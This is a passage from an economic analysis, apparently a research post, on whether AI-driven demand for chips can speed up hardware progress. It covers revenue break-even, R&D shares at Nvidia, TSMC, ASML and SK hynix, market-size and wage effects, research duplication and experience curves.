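A generative AI market of $200 billion a year falls short of the figure in every row of the table. It would leave $100 billion a year for equipment, enough to repay $600 billion only if the equipment lasts nearly ten years. This comparison somewhat understates what buyers earn from AI computing, because Alphabet and Meta also use it to improve search and advertising, and nobody records the resulting income as AI revenue. Adding cloud companies' sales to those of AI developers would overstate revenue, because when Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, its customers' money appears in both companies' accounts.

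The table also assumes that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first. New chips offer 49% more computing per dollar every year. If the rent on an old chip fell at the same pace, by about a third a year, $600 billion of equipment that lasts five years would have to earn $281 billion in its first year and $57 billion in its fifth. Rents have not fallen like that recently, and an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. Old chips hold their value while computing is scarce, but they would lose it quickly in a glut, when their owners would most need the income.

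These sums all cover one year's purchases. If a group of companies spends $600 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, it soon has five years' purchases to repay at once. That requires $791 billion a year after running costs, or about $1.6 trillion a year from customers, which is eight times the present market. Revenue must reach that level within about five years, so it has to grow by roughly 50% a year, or about 67% if the companies spend $1 trillion a year instead. These rates are far below recent growth, but few industries of this size have sustained them for five years.

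### An accelerator that can do a skilled job

People who think AI could support much larger spending often imagine a chip that does the work of a skilled employee. If the employee costs $100,000 a year and the chip costs $10,000 a year to run, including electricity, the employer saves $90,000 a year. Over five years, at a 10% discount rate, that saving is worth $341,000 today. The first buyers would be willing to pay that much for the chip, which is nearly ten times the price of a Blackwell chip.

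Buyers would not keep paying that much once there were many such chips. If accelerators sold for $35,000 each, about 1.7 million were sold in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of nearly 7 million a year. If each did one skilled person's job, employers would use the first ones for the best-paid work and the rest for less valuable work. The price depends on what the last chip sold can earn, because nobody needs to pay more for one chip than for an identical one.

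| Value of the last chip's work | Left after running costs | Most a buyer would pay for a chip |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a year | $90,000 | $341,000 |
| $50,000 a year | $40,000 | $152,000 |
| $20,000 a year | $10,000 | $38,000 |

The value of the work can therefore fall by up to four-fifths and buyers will still pay today's price. Some of that fall would come from competition for the same jobs, and some from the tasks AI can't yet do, which *GATE* treats as bottlenecks. For example, a company that keeps adding programmers, but not people to decide what to build, soon has little use for more programmers.

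Competition between sellers sets a second limit on the price. If several companies can make such a chip and can expand production, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of making it, however valuable the work it does. The saving then goes to employers and their customers. AI developers also compete with one another, as Anthropic's price cuts suggest. Sellers keep a large share of the value only while supply is scarce. The quadrupling of memory sales in 2026 shows how much they can collect during a shortage.

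So very valuable AI does not by itself guarantee very high spending on chips. If the price falls from $341,000 to $38,000, revenue rises only if buyers purchase more than nine times as many, which again requires an elasticity above one. The potential market is large enough. Wages make up roughly half of world output, or about $55 trillion a year, and the $1.6 trillion needed from customers is about 3% of that.

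Something like the thought experiment has already begun in programming. You and Bye suggest that the growth of 2026 came from AI coding agents, which write and test software largely by themselves and became good enough for wide use around the end of 2025. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026.

### Whether the spending can continue

Supporters of even larger spending point first to the shortage of computing. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's cloud revenue had grown 48% in a year, and Google's had more than doubled. Customers have also signed contracts for future computing. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* put its cloud division's backlog of orders at $240 billion, up 55% in one quarter.

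Revenue from AI users has grown unusually quickly too. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye argue that even if models stopped improving, revenue would keep growing for some time as more companies adopted them. They add that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year in 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving after that.

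The largest individual projects also look affordable on such figures. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer had doubled about every year since 2019, reaching $7 billion in March 2025. On that trend it would reach $200 billion in 2030. Such a machine would need to earn about $53 billion a year over five years, which is less than Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to limit the trend before money did, because the machine would need the power output of nine nuclear reactors.

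Sceptics answer that the spending comes years before the revenue meant to repay it, and increasingly depends on outside money. The four large companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months.

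On these figures, the four companies' operations produce roughly $700 billion a year before capital spending, so the companies had paid for almost all their investment themselves up to late 2026. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027 and their operations bring in no more than now, they will need about $300 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders. The gap should be smaller because their existing businesses are growing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

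AI developers have much less to fall back on. OpenAI lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes projections that OpenAI will use up another $85 billion of cash over 2026 and 2027. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion.

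Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but its margin was 15% before share-based pay and charges for a donation programme. Its users were therefore covering the cost of the computing it used at the time. But its commitments rise steeply, with about $71 billion due in the year to September 2027 and an average of about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. That average is nearly one and a half times its run rate in October 2026.

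Its growth has also begun to slow. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later, a pace of about 140% a year. If that pace lasted, it would still be more than enough to meet the commitments, and well above the 50% to 67% a year that the break-even calculation requires of the whole market.

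Investors have become less patient. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) described growing nervousness about the sums going into AI. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, their worst day ever, even though its cloud business was booming. Investors were also worried about slower growth in search, so the fall was not only about AI spending.

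The evidence up to the end of 2026 fits the supporters' account of demand better than the sceptics'. Customers are paying amounts for AI that few people expected two years earlier, and computing is scarce. But the sceptics are right that buyers are taking a financial risk. They have committed to equipment that pays off only if revenue keeps growing at a rate that is normal for a young industry but rare for one with hundreds of billions in sales. If growth slowed to 20% or 30% a year, which You and Bye describe as typical of mature technology companies, much of the equipment would not earn its 10% return, and buyers would cut their orders.

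### What a fall would do to the acceleration argument

A crash would have to be severe to bring chip sales back to their level before the boom. Sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash. The same fall from the $2.6 trillion forecast for 2027 would leave almost $1.8 trillion, more than twice the sales of 2025. If memory sales returned to their 2025 level and all other chip sales matched the 2026 forecast, the total would be about $1 trillion.

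The acceleration argument would still be weaker, because it needs sales to keep growing faster than research costs. If sales settled permanently at $1.8 trillion and research stayed at the same share of sales as before, then with r at about 5, the rise from $792 billion would pay for about six more doublings before research costs had grown as much as sales. That would sustain the trend for about a decade, perhaps with some acceleration at the start, but the acceleration wouldn't last. If sales fell back to the 2025 level and stayed there, the extra push from AI would be gone and the trend would gradually slow, as in the case of flat research spending.

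The timing of a fall in AI spending also matters, because chip companies decide on research years before they sell the result, based on the sales they expect. If AI spending fell in 2028, for example, Intel's 14A process would reach the market just as customers were cancelling orders. Chip companies that had been through such a slump would probably demand firmer commitments before developing the next process, even after sales recovered.

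Price-performance might improve for a while during a crash, even without better technology, as Nvidia and the memory makers cut their wide margins and bankrupt owners sold used accelerators cheaply.

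## How much of the AI money reaches hardware research

Premise 4 of the acceleration argument is that a good part of what buyers spend on AI computing reaches research on better hardware. Much of the money goes first to Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $177.8 billion for the six months to July 2026. It spent 7.5 cents of each dollar on its own research, 1.5 cents on sales and administration, and 25 cents on making its products. Most of that 25 cents went to foundries, memory makers and other suppliers. Nvidia kept the other 66 cents as operating profit.

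The suppliers do research too. Nvidia doesn't publish how the 25 cents is split among them, but suppose TSMC gets 10 cents for making and packaging the processors, memory makers get 10, and makers of boards and cooling equipment get 5. At their recent rates, TSMC would spend about 0.65 cents on research and the memory makers about 0.4. They would also spend a little over 4 cents on factories and equipment. If three-quarters of that goes to toolmakers that put 14% of their sales into research, as ASML does, the toolmakers' research adds almost half a cent.

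In total, about 9 cents of each dollar goes to research. More than four-fifths of that is Nvidia's own work on chip design, networking and software. Only about 1.5 cents goes to research on smaller transistors, denser memory and better machines. That is still a large sum. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to October 2026, and at that rate 1.5 cents per dollar comes to about $7 billion a year, compared with about $8 billion for TSMC's entire research budget in 2025.

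### Research budgets since 2022

The table covers one company at each stage. Nvidia's 2025 figures come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, a compilation of its filings, and TSMC's come from its own accounts. TSMC's research spending for 2022 comes from the data site Stock Alarm. ASML's 2025 figures come from its *Q4 2025 and full-year financial results* (2026). For the memory maker SK hynix, revenue for 2025 comes from StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2026), and research spending up to September 2026 comes from *SK하이닉스 설비투자 올해 3분기까지 31조원…사상 최대 규모* (이, 2026). The other 2022 figures come from the companies' annual reports. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its "2022" runs to January 2023.

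| Company | Period | Revenue | Research | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2022 | $27.0 billion | $7.3 billion | 27% |
| | 2025 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 8.6% |
| | half-year to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 7.5% |
| TSMC | 2022 | NT$2,264 billion | NT$163 billion | 7.2% |
| | 2025 | NT$3,809 billion | NT$246 billion | 6.5% |
| ASML | 2022 | €21.2 billion | €3.3 billion | 15% |
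| | 2025 | €32.7 billion | €4.7 billion | 14% |
| SK hynix | 2022 | 44.6 trillion won | 4.9 trillion won | 11% |
| | 2025 | 97.1 trillion won | 6.7 trillion won | 6.9% |
| | January–September 2026 | about 235 trillion won | 10.1 trillion won | 4.3% |

Research spending rose at all four companies, but more slowly than revenue. From 2022 to 2025, Nvidia's revenue grew eightfold while its research spending grew 2.5-fold. Out of every extra $100 of revenue, Nvidia put about $6 into research, TSMC $5, ASML $13 and SK hynix a little over $3.

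This weakens the previous section's assumption that chip companies spend a fixed share of sales on research. For each 1% rise in revenue, research spending rose by about 0.8% at TSMC and ASML and only 0.4% at Nvidia and SK hynix. If that response is η, sales keep up with research costs only when the price elasticity of demand is at least 1 + 1/(r × η). With r at 5.1, the threshold is 1.25 for an η of 0.8 and 1.49 for an η of 0.4. The rough estimate of price elasticity for the 1985 to 1995 chip market, 1.4, lies between these thresholds.

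Three years may be too short to show the full response, since a company can't hire and train engineers as fast as it can raise prices. SK hynix's research spending nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 상반기 설비투자 18.3조·연구개발 6조...반도체 투자 가속*), but its revenue grew even faster.

TSMC's research budget gives the best view of research on manufacturing processes, and its growth has not accelerated. It grew by 14.8% a year from 2016 to 2022 and by 14.7% a year from 2022 to 2025. AI demand may still have sustained that growth, because a foundry that depended mainly on phones might have had to increase its budget more slowly. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones only 21% (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*).

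The four companies are also among the winners of the boom, so their figures overstate the growth in research spending across the industry. Intel cut its research spending from $17.5 billion in 2022 to a little under $14 billion in 2025. That cut was larger than TSMC's increase over the same years, although Intel's budget covers processor design as well as manufacturing. Samsung, which makes phones and televisions as well as chips, raised its research spending by 7.8% in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026).

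### Where the rest went

Much more of the money went to shareholders than to research. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $45.3 billion on dividends and share buybacks, 3.4 times its research budget. It spent another $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). That is roughly ten times what it spent on research in the first nine months of the year. Even ASML, which puts the largest share of extra revenue into research, returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025 and spent €4.7 billion on research.

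TSMC spent far more on factories than on research. It planned $64 billion of capital spending for 2026, about eight times its 2025 research budget, and was building or equipping about 20 fabs at once instead of the usual four or five. SK hynix's capital spending in the first nine months was three times its research spending.

The investment rule explains why so little of a windfall goes to research. Extra cash doesn't make a weak project profitable. Nvidia could already afford every project it thought worthwhile, so extra profit changed its research plans only if it led the company to expect larger sales. Cash matters more to a company that is short of it, such as Intel in 2025.

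Some spending outside the research budget also supports research. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put its commitments to suppliers at $95.2 billion in January 2026. Orders that large give foundries and memory makers more reason to develop their next generation of technology. The same document lists $27 billion of multi-year agreements to rent cloud computing, which Nvidia says it needs for its research. Part of the money for AI hardware research therefore goes back to the owners of AI hardware.

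### Why extra demand raises prices first

If demand jumps while factories are full, buyers bid up the price of existing output until new factories open. SK hynix decided in August 2026 to build two more, at a combined cost of 54.3 trillion won. According to 권, construction of the first, for flash storage, starts in February 2027, and its first clean room (the dust-free hall where chips are made) should open in December 2028. The second, for working memory, should follow in June 2029.

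Memory prices in 2026 show how strong the effect can be. SK hynix expected demand for working memory, measured by quantity, to grow by around 25% in 2026, and demand for flash storage by a little under 20% (박 and 권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 영업이익률 76% 역대 최고…AI 메모리로 수익성 '신기록'*). WSTS forecast that world memory revenue would rise 4.5-fold. If the quantity sold rose by a quarter, the average price would rise about 3.6-fold, though some of that increase would reflect a shift towards more expensive types of memory.

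Most of the increase became profit. In the third quarter, SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80% (SK hynix, 2026). It expects the shortage to last through 2030. The company blames the shortage on the time needed to build factories and the growing difficulty of the technology (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*).

Scarcity can undo much of the benefit of technical progress for buyers. For example, if memory made up 15% of a server's cost and memory prices tripled, the server would cost 30% more. With price-performance improving by 49% a year, that increase would cancel about eight months of progress. Something similar has happened to customers who rent computing. Three years of progress at that rate should have cut the rent on an H100 by about 70%, but the rent rose.

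People who wanted memory for purposes other than AI had to pay more or go without. SK hynix planned to use more than 60% of its working-memory wafers for AI products in 2026, according to *SK hynix doubles FY2025 profit to 47.2T won*, from the investor news feed Rallies. That would leave about 40% for everything else, down from about 55% a year earlier. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of all memory capacity. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, IDC expected the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 than in 2025 and phone shipments to fall by about 14%. It also expected sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027.

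This crowding out matters because sales of chips for phones and computers used to fund much of chip research. If AI buyers spend $100 more on memory and phone makers therefore spend $60 less on other chips, total chip sales rise by only $40.

High prices give sellers a reason to develop the next product if they expect those prices to last. A temporary shortage is a weaker incentive, because the quickest way to profit from it is to make more of an existing chip. More than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is already under long-term contract with 14 customers. The contracts include agreed price ranges, and some customers want contracts longer than the usual five years. Such contracts let a memory maker plan research more confidently than in earlier booms, when a shortage often ended in a glut.

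High profits can also make it easier to adopt a new process. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 as the company began selling 2 nm chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported record profits in the same quarter. A company with thin margins would have found the early costs of 2 nm harder to bear. Bajarin thinks suppliers can pass on such costs because AI customers judge a chip by the revenue its computing brings in and don't haggle over transistor prices.

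### What drug research suggests about larger markets

Economists call the effect of expected sales on research the market-size effect. It is hard to measure because successful research also creates large markets. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation*, a study of new drugs in the United States from 1970 to 2000, by using changes in the age of the population, which drug companies do not control. As the baby boomers grew older, the potential market for drugs taken in middle age expanded relative to the market for drugs taken by the young.

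When demographic change raised the potential market for a category of drugs by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in that category rose by about 4%. The increase was about 6% when counting generics, which copy existing drugs. This is strong evidence that companies direct research towards larger markets.

The size of the response in drugs can't be applied to chips. If a 1% larger market always brought 4% more new products, doubling the market would bring 16 times as many, which no chip company could manage. Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories with one another, and a drug company can increase research on one disease by moving chemists off another. Chip companies can likewise improve AI accelerators faster by moving engineers from phone chips, but to increase total chip research they have to attract people and money from outside the industry. Demographic change is also much easier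 to foresee decades ahead than demand for AI is.

A later study, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Pierre Dubois and colleagues, 2015), estimated a much weaker effect, with a 1% increase in expected revenue bringing 0.23% more new drugs. Doubling the market would then lead to roughly 17% more. The responses of 0.4% to 0.8% at the four chip companies lie between the two drug studies' estimates, but they measure research spending, while the drug studies count finished products. If some of the extra spending went into higher prices for the same research, it would bring fewer extra products than its size suggests.

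### Higher pay for the same researchers

Most research spending is pay, and training a new scientist takes years, so when the government suddenly funds more research, laboratories bid up the pay of existing scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) compared the earnings of scientists and engineers in American household surveys from 1968 to 1994 with changes in research spending. He found that federal spending raised their pay significantly, most of all in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignore these pay increases may overstate the effect of research funding by 30% to 50%.

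An increase in funding buys only 67% to 77% of the extra research it appears to buy. If the same proportions applied to TSMC, its 51% budget increase from 2022 to 2025 would have paid for 34% to 39% more research, before allowing for ordinary inflation.

SK hynix may be a more extreme case. In 2025 it agreed with its unions to set aside a tenth of its operating profit for bonuses, which would be about 8 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its total research spending for the first nine months was 10 trillion won. Accountants normally count researchers' bonuses as research costs, so part of the recent jump in the research budget probably reflects higher pay for existing staff. To reward staff, the company also set aside about 10 trillion won of the shares it was buying back. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment would not correct for this because it relies on the average pay of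 all graduates, so a bonus paid only to chip engineers would look like additional engineers.

In some ways this problem should be less severe for chip research than it was for American defence research. Chip companies hire all over the world, and they can recruit from software firms and universities. They also spend much of their research money on test wafers, machines and computing rather than salaries. But people who know how to develop a 2 nm process are scarcer than physicists in general, so their pay could rise more. High pay does attract students, so the supply of researchers should respond more to pay over ten years than over three.

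### Whether a dominant seller has reason to improve its chips

Nvidia dominates the market for AI accelerators, TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Economists have opposing arguments about how much research such companies will do. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist's new product replaces its own old one. If a dominant seller earns $10 billion a year from its present chip and would earn $14 billion from a better one, the better chip is worth only $4 billion a year to it. An outsider who could take over the market would gain the full $14 billion, so the outsider has more reason to do the research.

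Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) added the threat of competition. If a rival brings out the better chip first, the two companies might cut prices until each earns $5 billion a year. The dominant seller can protect $9 billion a year by bringing out the chip before the rival, while the rival would gain only $5 billion by being first. A dominant company that expects serious competition can have the stronger incentive to develop the chip.

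The best evidence on chips comes from the competition between Intel and AMD. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models the market for PC processors and simulates it without AMD. In the simulation, processor quality improves 4.2% faster. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to compete with the ones it has already sold, and without a rival it can charge more when their owners upgrade. But the higher prices also cost consumers $12 billion a year. The price increase could easily outweigh such a small gain in quality, which would make price-performance worse.

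Nvidia has a similar incentive to make its old chips obsolete, and it also has rivals to worry about. Size also helps with fixed research costs. Conversable Economist notes that independent foundries spread these costs over many customers, whereas a company that makes only its own chips bears them alone. Nvidia's research budget grew by 36% a year from 2022 to 2025, so dominance does not seem to have stopped it from doing research. The effect of its dominance on prices is clearer, since a gross margin of 75% means that customers pay four times what the products cost Nvidia.

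### Research money from outside the chip companies

That margin gives large customers a reason to design their own accelerators. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia products that cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. If the company spent $1 billion a year designing equally good chips and had them made for the same $2.5 billion, it would save $6.5 billion a year. If its chips were only half as good, it would need twice as many but still save $4 billion, ignoring the extra electricity and space. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was developing one with Broadcom.

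The table leaves out all of this research, much of which is hidden in the companies' much larger research budgets. Counting it would raise the share of AI money that reaches research above 9 cents. But most of this spending pays for several teams to design chips for similar work, and only the part spent on purchases from Broadcom, TSMC and memory makers helps fund better manufacturing.

Investors in chip start-ups can profit when the start-ups compete with Nvidia or sell to it. Nvidia licensed technology from the start-up Groq in December 2025, and its accounts for the quarter to July 2026 include a $2.9 billion payment under Groq's name. By then Nvidia had an accelerator called the Groq 3 LPX in full production. Payments of that size encourage investors to fund other chip start-ups.

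Much less private money goes to new ways of manufacturing. Substrate, an American start-up that wants to print chips with X-rays, had raised about $100 million by late 2025. That December, the US government agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, which is developing a new light source, based on particle accelerators, for EUV machines. Together, the two sums would fund less than three weeks of ASML's research. Investors have good reason to hesitate, because EUV took about thirty years to go from its first images to a product. A new method that worked could still matter a great deal, because it might cut the cost of the most expensive step in chipmaking.

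Government programmes, which don't need a commercial return, are much larger. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support factories and about $11 billion for research through the Commerce Department. Spread over five years, the research money is a little over $2 billion a year, about 3% of what American chip companies spend on research. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to bring together €43 billion of public and private money, mostly for factories, with €3.3 billion from the EU budget for a programme centred on research and trial production lines.

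China's main semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its third phase in 2024. It buys stakes in chip and equipment companies, so only part of that sum will pay for research. American and allied export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines, so many of its engineers are trying to reproduce equipment that ASML already sells. Their work adds to global research spending without improving the world's best chips. It could improve price-performance later if Chinese toolmakers found a cheaper method or forced ASML to lower its prices.

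## Whether more research money makes chips improve faster

The last premise of the acceleration argument is that more research brings faster progress. The world's total AI computing power, whose growth people often cite as evidence for this, rises both when each dollar buys a better chip and when companies spend more dollars, but only the first speeds up the hardware trend.

### Better chips and more chips

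The table separates the two, using Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers spent on AI accelerators and how much computing they got for it.

| | 2024 compared with 2023 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, adjusted for inflation | × 3.1 | × 1.6 |
| Computing per dollar | × 1.2 | × 1.9 |
| Computing bought | × 3.8 | × 3.1 |

In 2024 buyers got almost four times as much computing as the year before. Chips provided only 23% more computing per dollar, so nearly all of that growth came from larger budgets. In 2025 gains in computing per dollar contributed somewhat more to growth than extra spending did.

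The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If computing per dollar grew by 49% a year, spending must have grown by about 68% a year. In 2023, when chips were hardly improving, the computing power sold grew faster, by about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

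The same split appears at individual companies. Broadcom makes TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs for itself. Its TPU shipments rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and most of the added computing power came from shipping more chips. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing grew about fourfold each year.

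Some models assume that such rapid buying must be very expensive. In *GATE*, the cost of new computing relative to its ordinary price is

((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

where x is the computing added in a year as a share of all that exists. Adding a quarter to the stock costs twice the ordinary price, and doubling it costs ten times. Yet the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while a dollar bought more computing than before. The default setting was much too pessimistic for that year, though the memory shortage of 2026 shows that the difficulty it describes is real.

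### Why a larger budget may not bring quicker results

Extra research money can fail to speed up progress in several ways. One is that companies may pay for the same discovery more than once. At least five large technology companies now design accelerators for similar AI work, and if each finds the same way to move data around a chip, they have all paid for the same advance. Duplication has some value as insurance in case one approach fails. Chipmakers funded several successors to older lithography in the 1990s, and the one that worked, EUV, had ranked fourth.

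Trained people are also scarce, so some of the extra money goes to higher pay, as Goolsbee found. New recruits add little at first, and experienced engineers have to stop their own work to teach them.

More money can't easily shorten chip experiments. A wafer made with an advanced process spends around three months in the fab and goes through more than a thousand steps. Engineers measure the finished transistors, change the recipe and start again. A richer laboratory can try more recipes in each round and give its wafers priority, but it still has to wait for one round to finish before planning the next.

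Suppose half of the time needed to develop a process is fixed in this way, and the other half is inversely proportional to the budget. Doubling the budget cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of what it was, so progress is 1.33 times as fast. Multiplying the budget by ten cuts the time to 0.55, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. No budget can make progress more than twice as fast.

The duplication exponent λ describes how much doing more research at the same time raises the rate of progress. In this example, λ is 0.42 for the doubling but 0.26 for the tenfold increase, so a value estimated from small changes in funding can overstate the effect of a very large one.

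### Estimates of λ and a tenfold increase in research

Nobody has measured λ well for chips. Bloom and colleagues used 1 in their main calculation and 0.75 as an alternative. The default in *GATE* is much lower, at 0.14, which is the product of the 0.4 and 0.35 described earlier. The 0.4 comes from a study of the chess program Stockfish and is only a weak guide, as *GATE* acknowledges. *GATE* gives no source for the 0.35, which means that a 1% rise in spending brings 0.35% more research labour.

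*GATE*'s table gives a range of 0.0625 to 1 around the default, but the explanation below it puts the lower value at 0.25. The two match once the same kind of discount is applied, since 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The upper end assumes a λ of 1 and no discount. Across this range, a tenfold increase in spending would make progress anywhere from 1.15 to 10 times as fast, so the value is close to unknown.

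Evidence from chess software may not apply well to chipmaking. A programmer can test a change to Stockfish at almost no cost by having computers play thousands of games against the old version, whereas testing a change to a chip process uses wafers and takes months. That suggests a lower λ for chips. On the other hand, chip research covers many separate problems in materials, circuits, memory and packaging, so a larger workforce can divide up the work more easily than the contributors to a single program can.

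The 0.35 looks too low unless spending rises suddenly. It implies that a tenfold budget would buy only 2.2 times as much research, so each hour of a researcher's work would cost about 4.5 times as much. That could happen if every company tried to hire the same engineers in one year, but over ten years universities would train more. Goolsbee's results suggest that around 70% of extra money buys extra research. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.7 instead of 0.35 gives a λ of 0.28, which means that spending ten times as much would nearly double the rate of progress.

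The next table shows the effect of a sudden tenfold increase in research for several values. It assumes that price-performance had been doubling every two years, that r (the doublings gained when total research doubles) is 5, and that research keeps growing by 7% a year after the jump, as it did before.

| λ | Rate of progress just after the increase | First doubling time | Doublings in ten years |
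|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | unchanged | 24 months | 5 |
| 0.14 | × 1.4 | 17 months | 7 |
| 0.4 | × 2.5 | 10 months | 11 |
| 0.75 | × 5.6 | 4 months | 15 |
| 1 | × 10 | 2.4 months | 17 |

The doubling times in the third column apply only at the start. Progress then slows because each doubling makes the next one harder, and it slows soonest where it began fastest. With λ at 1, the industry gets 17 doublings in ten years instead of the 50 that the initial rate would give. Even so, 12 extra doublings would make chips about 4,000 times better than they would be without the increase, while two extra would make them about four times better. Someone could accept every other premise of the acceleration argument and still expect either outcome.

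AI has increased chip research by less than a factor of ten. World chip sales are set to rise about 2.3-fold from 2025 to 2026. If research responds as it did at the four companies in the previous section, rising 0.4% to 0.8% for each 1% rise in sales, it would eventually grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, though part of that increase would have happened without AI. With λ at 0.4, the full increase would make progress 14% to 30% faster and shorten a two-year doubling time to 18 to 21 months. With λ at 0.14, progress would be 5% to 10% faster, a change that would take many years of data to detect.

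### Whether making more chips is enough

There is another way for demand to speed up progress, which does not depend on research budgets. In many industries the cost of a product falls by a steady percentage each time the number ever made doubles. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers find wasted steps, and suppliers improve their parts. This is the experience curve:

cost = a × (units ever made)^(−b)

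With b at 0.32, cost falls by 20% for each doubling. If the curve describes cause and effect, ordering more AI chips is enough to improve them, and research spending understates the effect of demand on chip progress.

Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this idea on 62 technologies. For each past date, they used several formulas to predict later costs using only earlier data, then compared the predictions with actual costs. The experience curve did best, but a formula in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year was nearly as good, because output of most of these technologies grew at a steady percentage rate. If the total number ever made doubles every year and cost falls by 20% a year, the data fit "20% a year" and "20% per doubling" equally well.

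The formulas give different predictions only when output changes pace. If output speeds up so that the total number ever made doubles twice a year, the steady formula still predicts a 20% fall in cost each year, while the experience curve predicts 36%. Even then, a researcher has to rule out the opposite explanation, that falling costs attracted the extra buyers.

François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer (2022) looked for such a case in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*. During the Second World War, the American government ordered aircraft, ships and vehicles because it needed them to fight, not because they had become cheap. Output rose and fell with the war, so it rose less steadily with time than in peacetime. Lafond and his colleagues attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that would have continued regardless of output. In the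 example above, that split would mean costs fell 28% a year after output sped up, which is between the two predictions.

This is good evidence that demand can lower costs, but it applies only partly to chips. Wartime factories built large numbers of existing designs with inexperienced workers, who had a lot to learn on the job. Chips improve mostly through new designs and processes. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output within a generation. But experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven, so a company loses much of the cost advantage it gained from making one chip when it moves to the next.

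The AI boom also adds less manufacturing experience than one would expect from the sales figures. Chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If a wafer yields about 40 of them, a rough average for chips this large, they took about half a million wafers. One 2 nm fab of the size in IBS's estimate would process that many in ten months, and TSMC ships well over ten million wafers a year, including those made on older processes. AI chips have given engineers much more practice in packaging and in high-bandwidth memory, which few other products use.

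Prices also did not follow the experience curve, which implies that computing should get cheaper fastest when output grows fastest. In 2023 and early 2024, the amount of AI computing sold grew at its highest rate, but computing per dollar rose by only 6% a year. The curve describes costs, though, and outsiders see mainly prices. Costs may have fallen faster than prices, because Nvidia had no need to pass on any savings while chips were scarce.

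### How often new generations arrive

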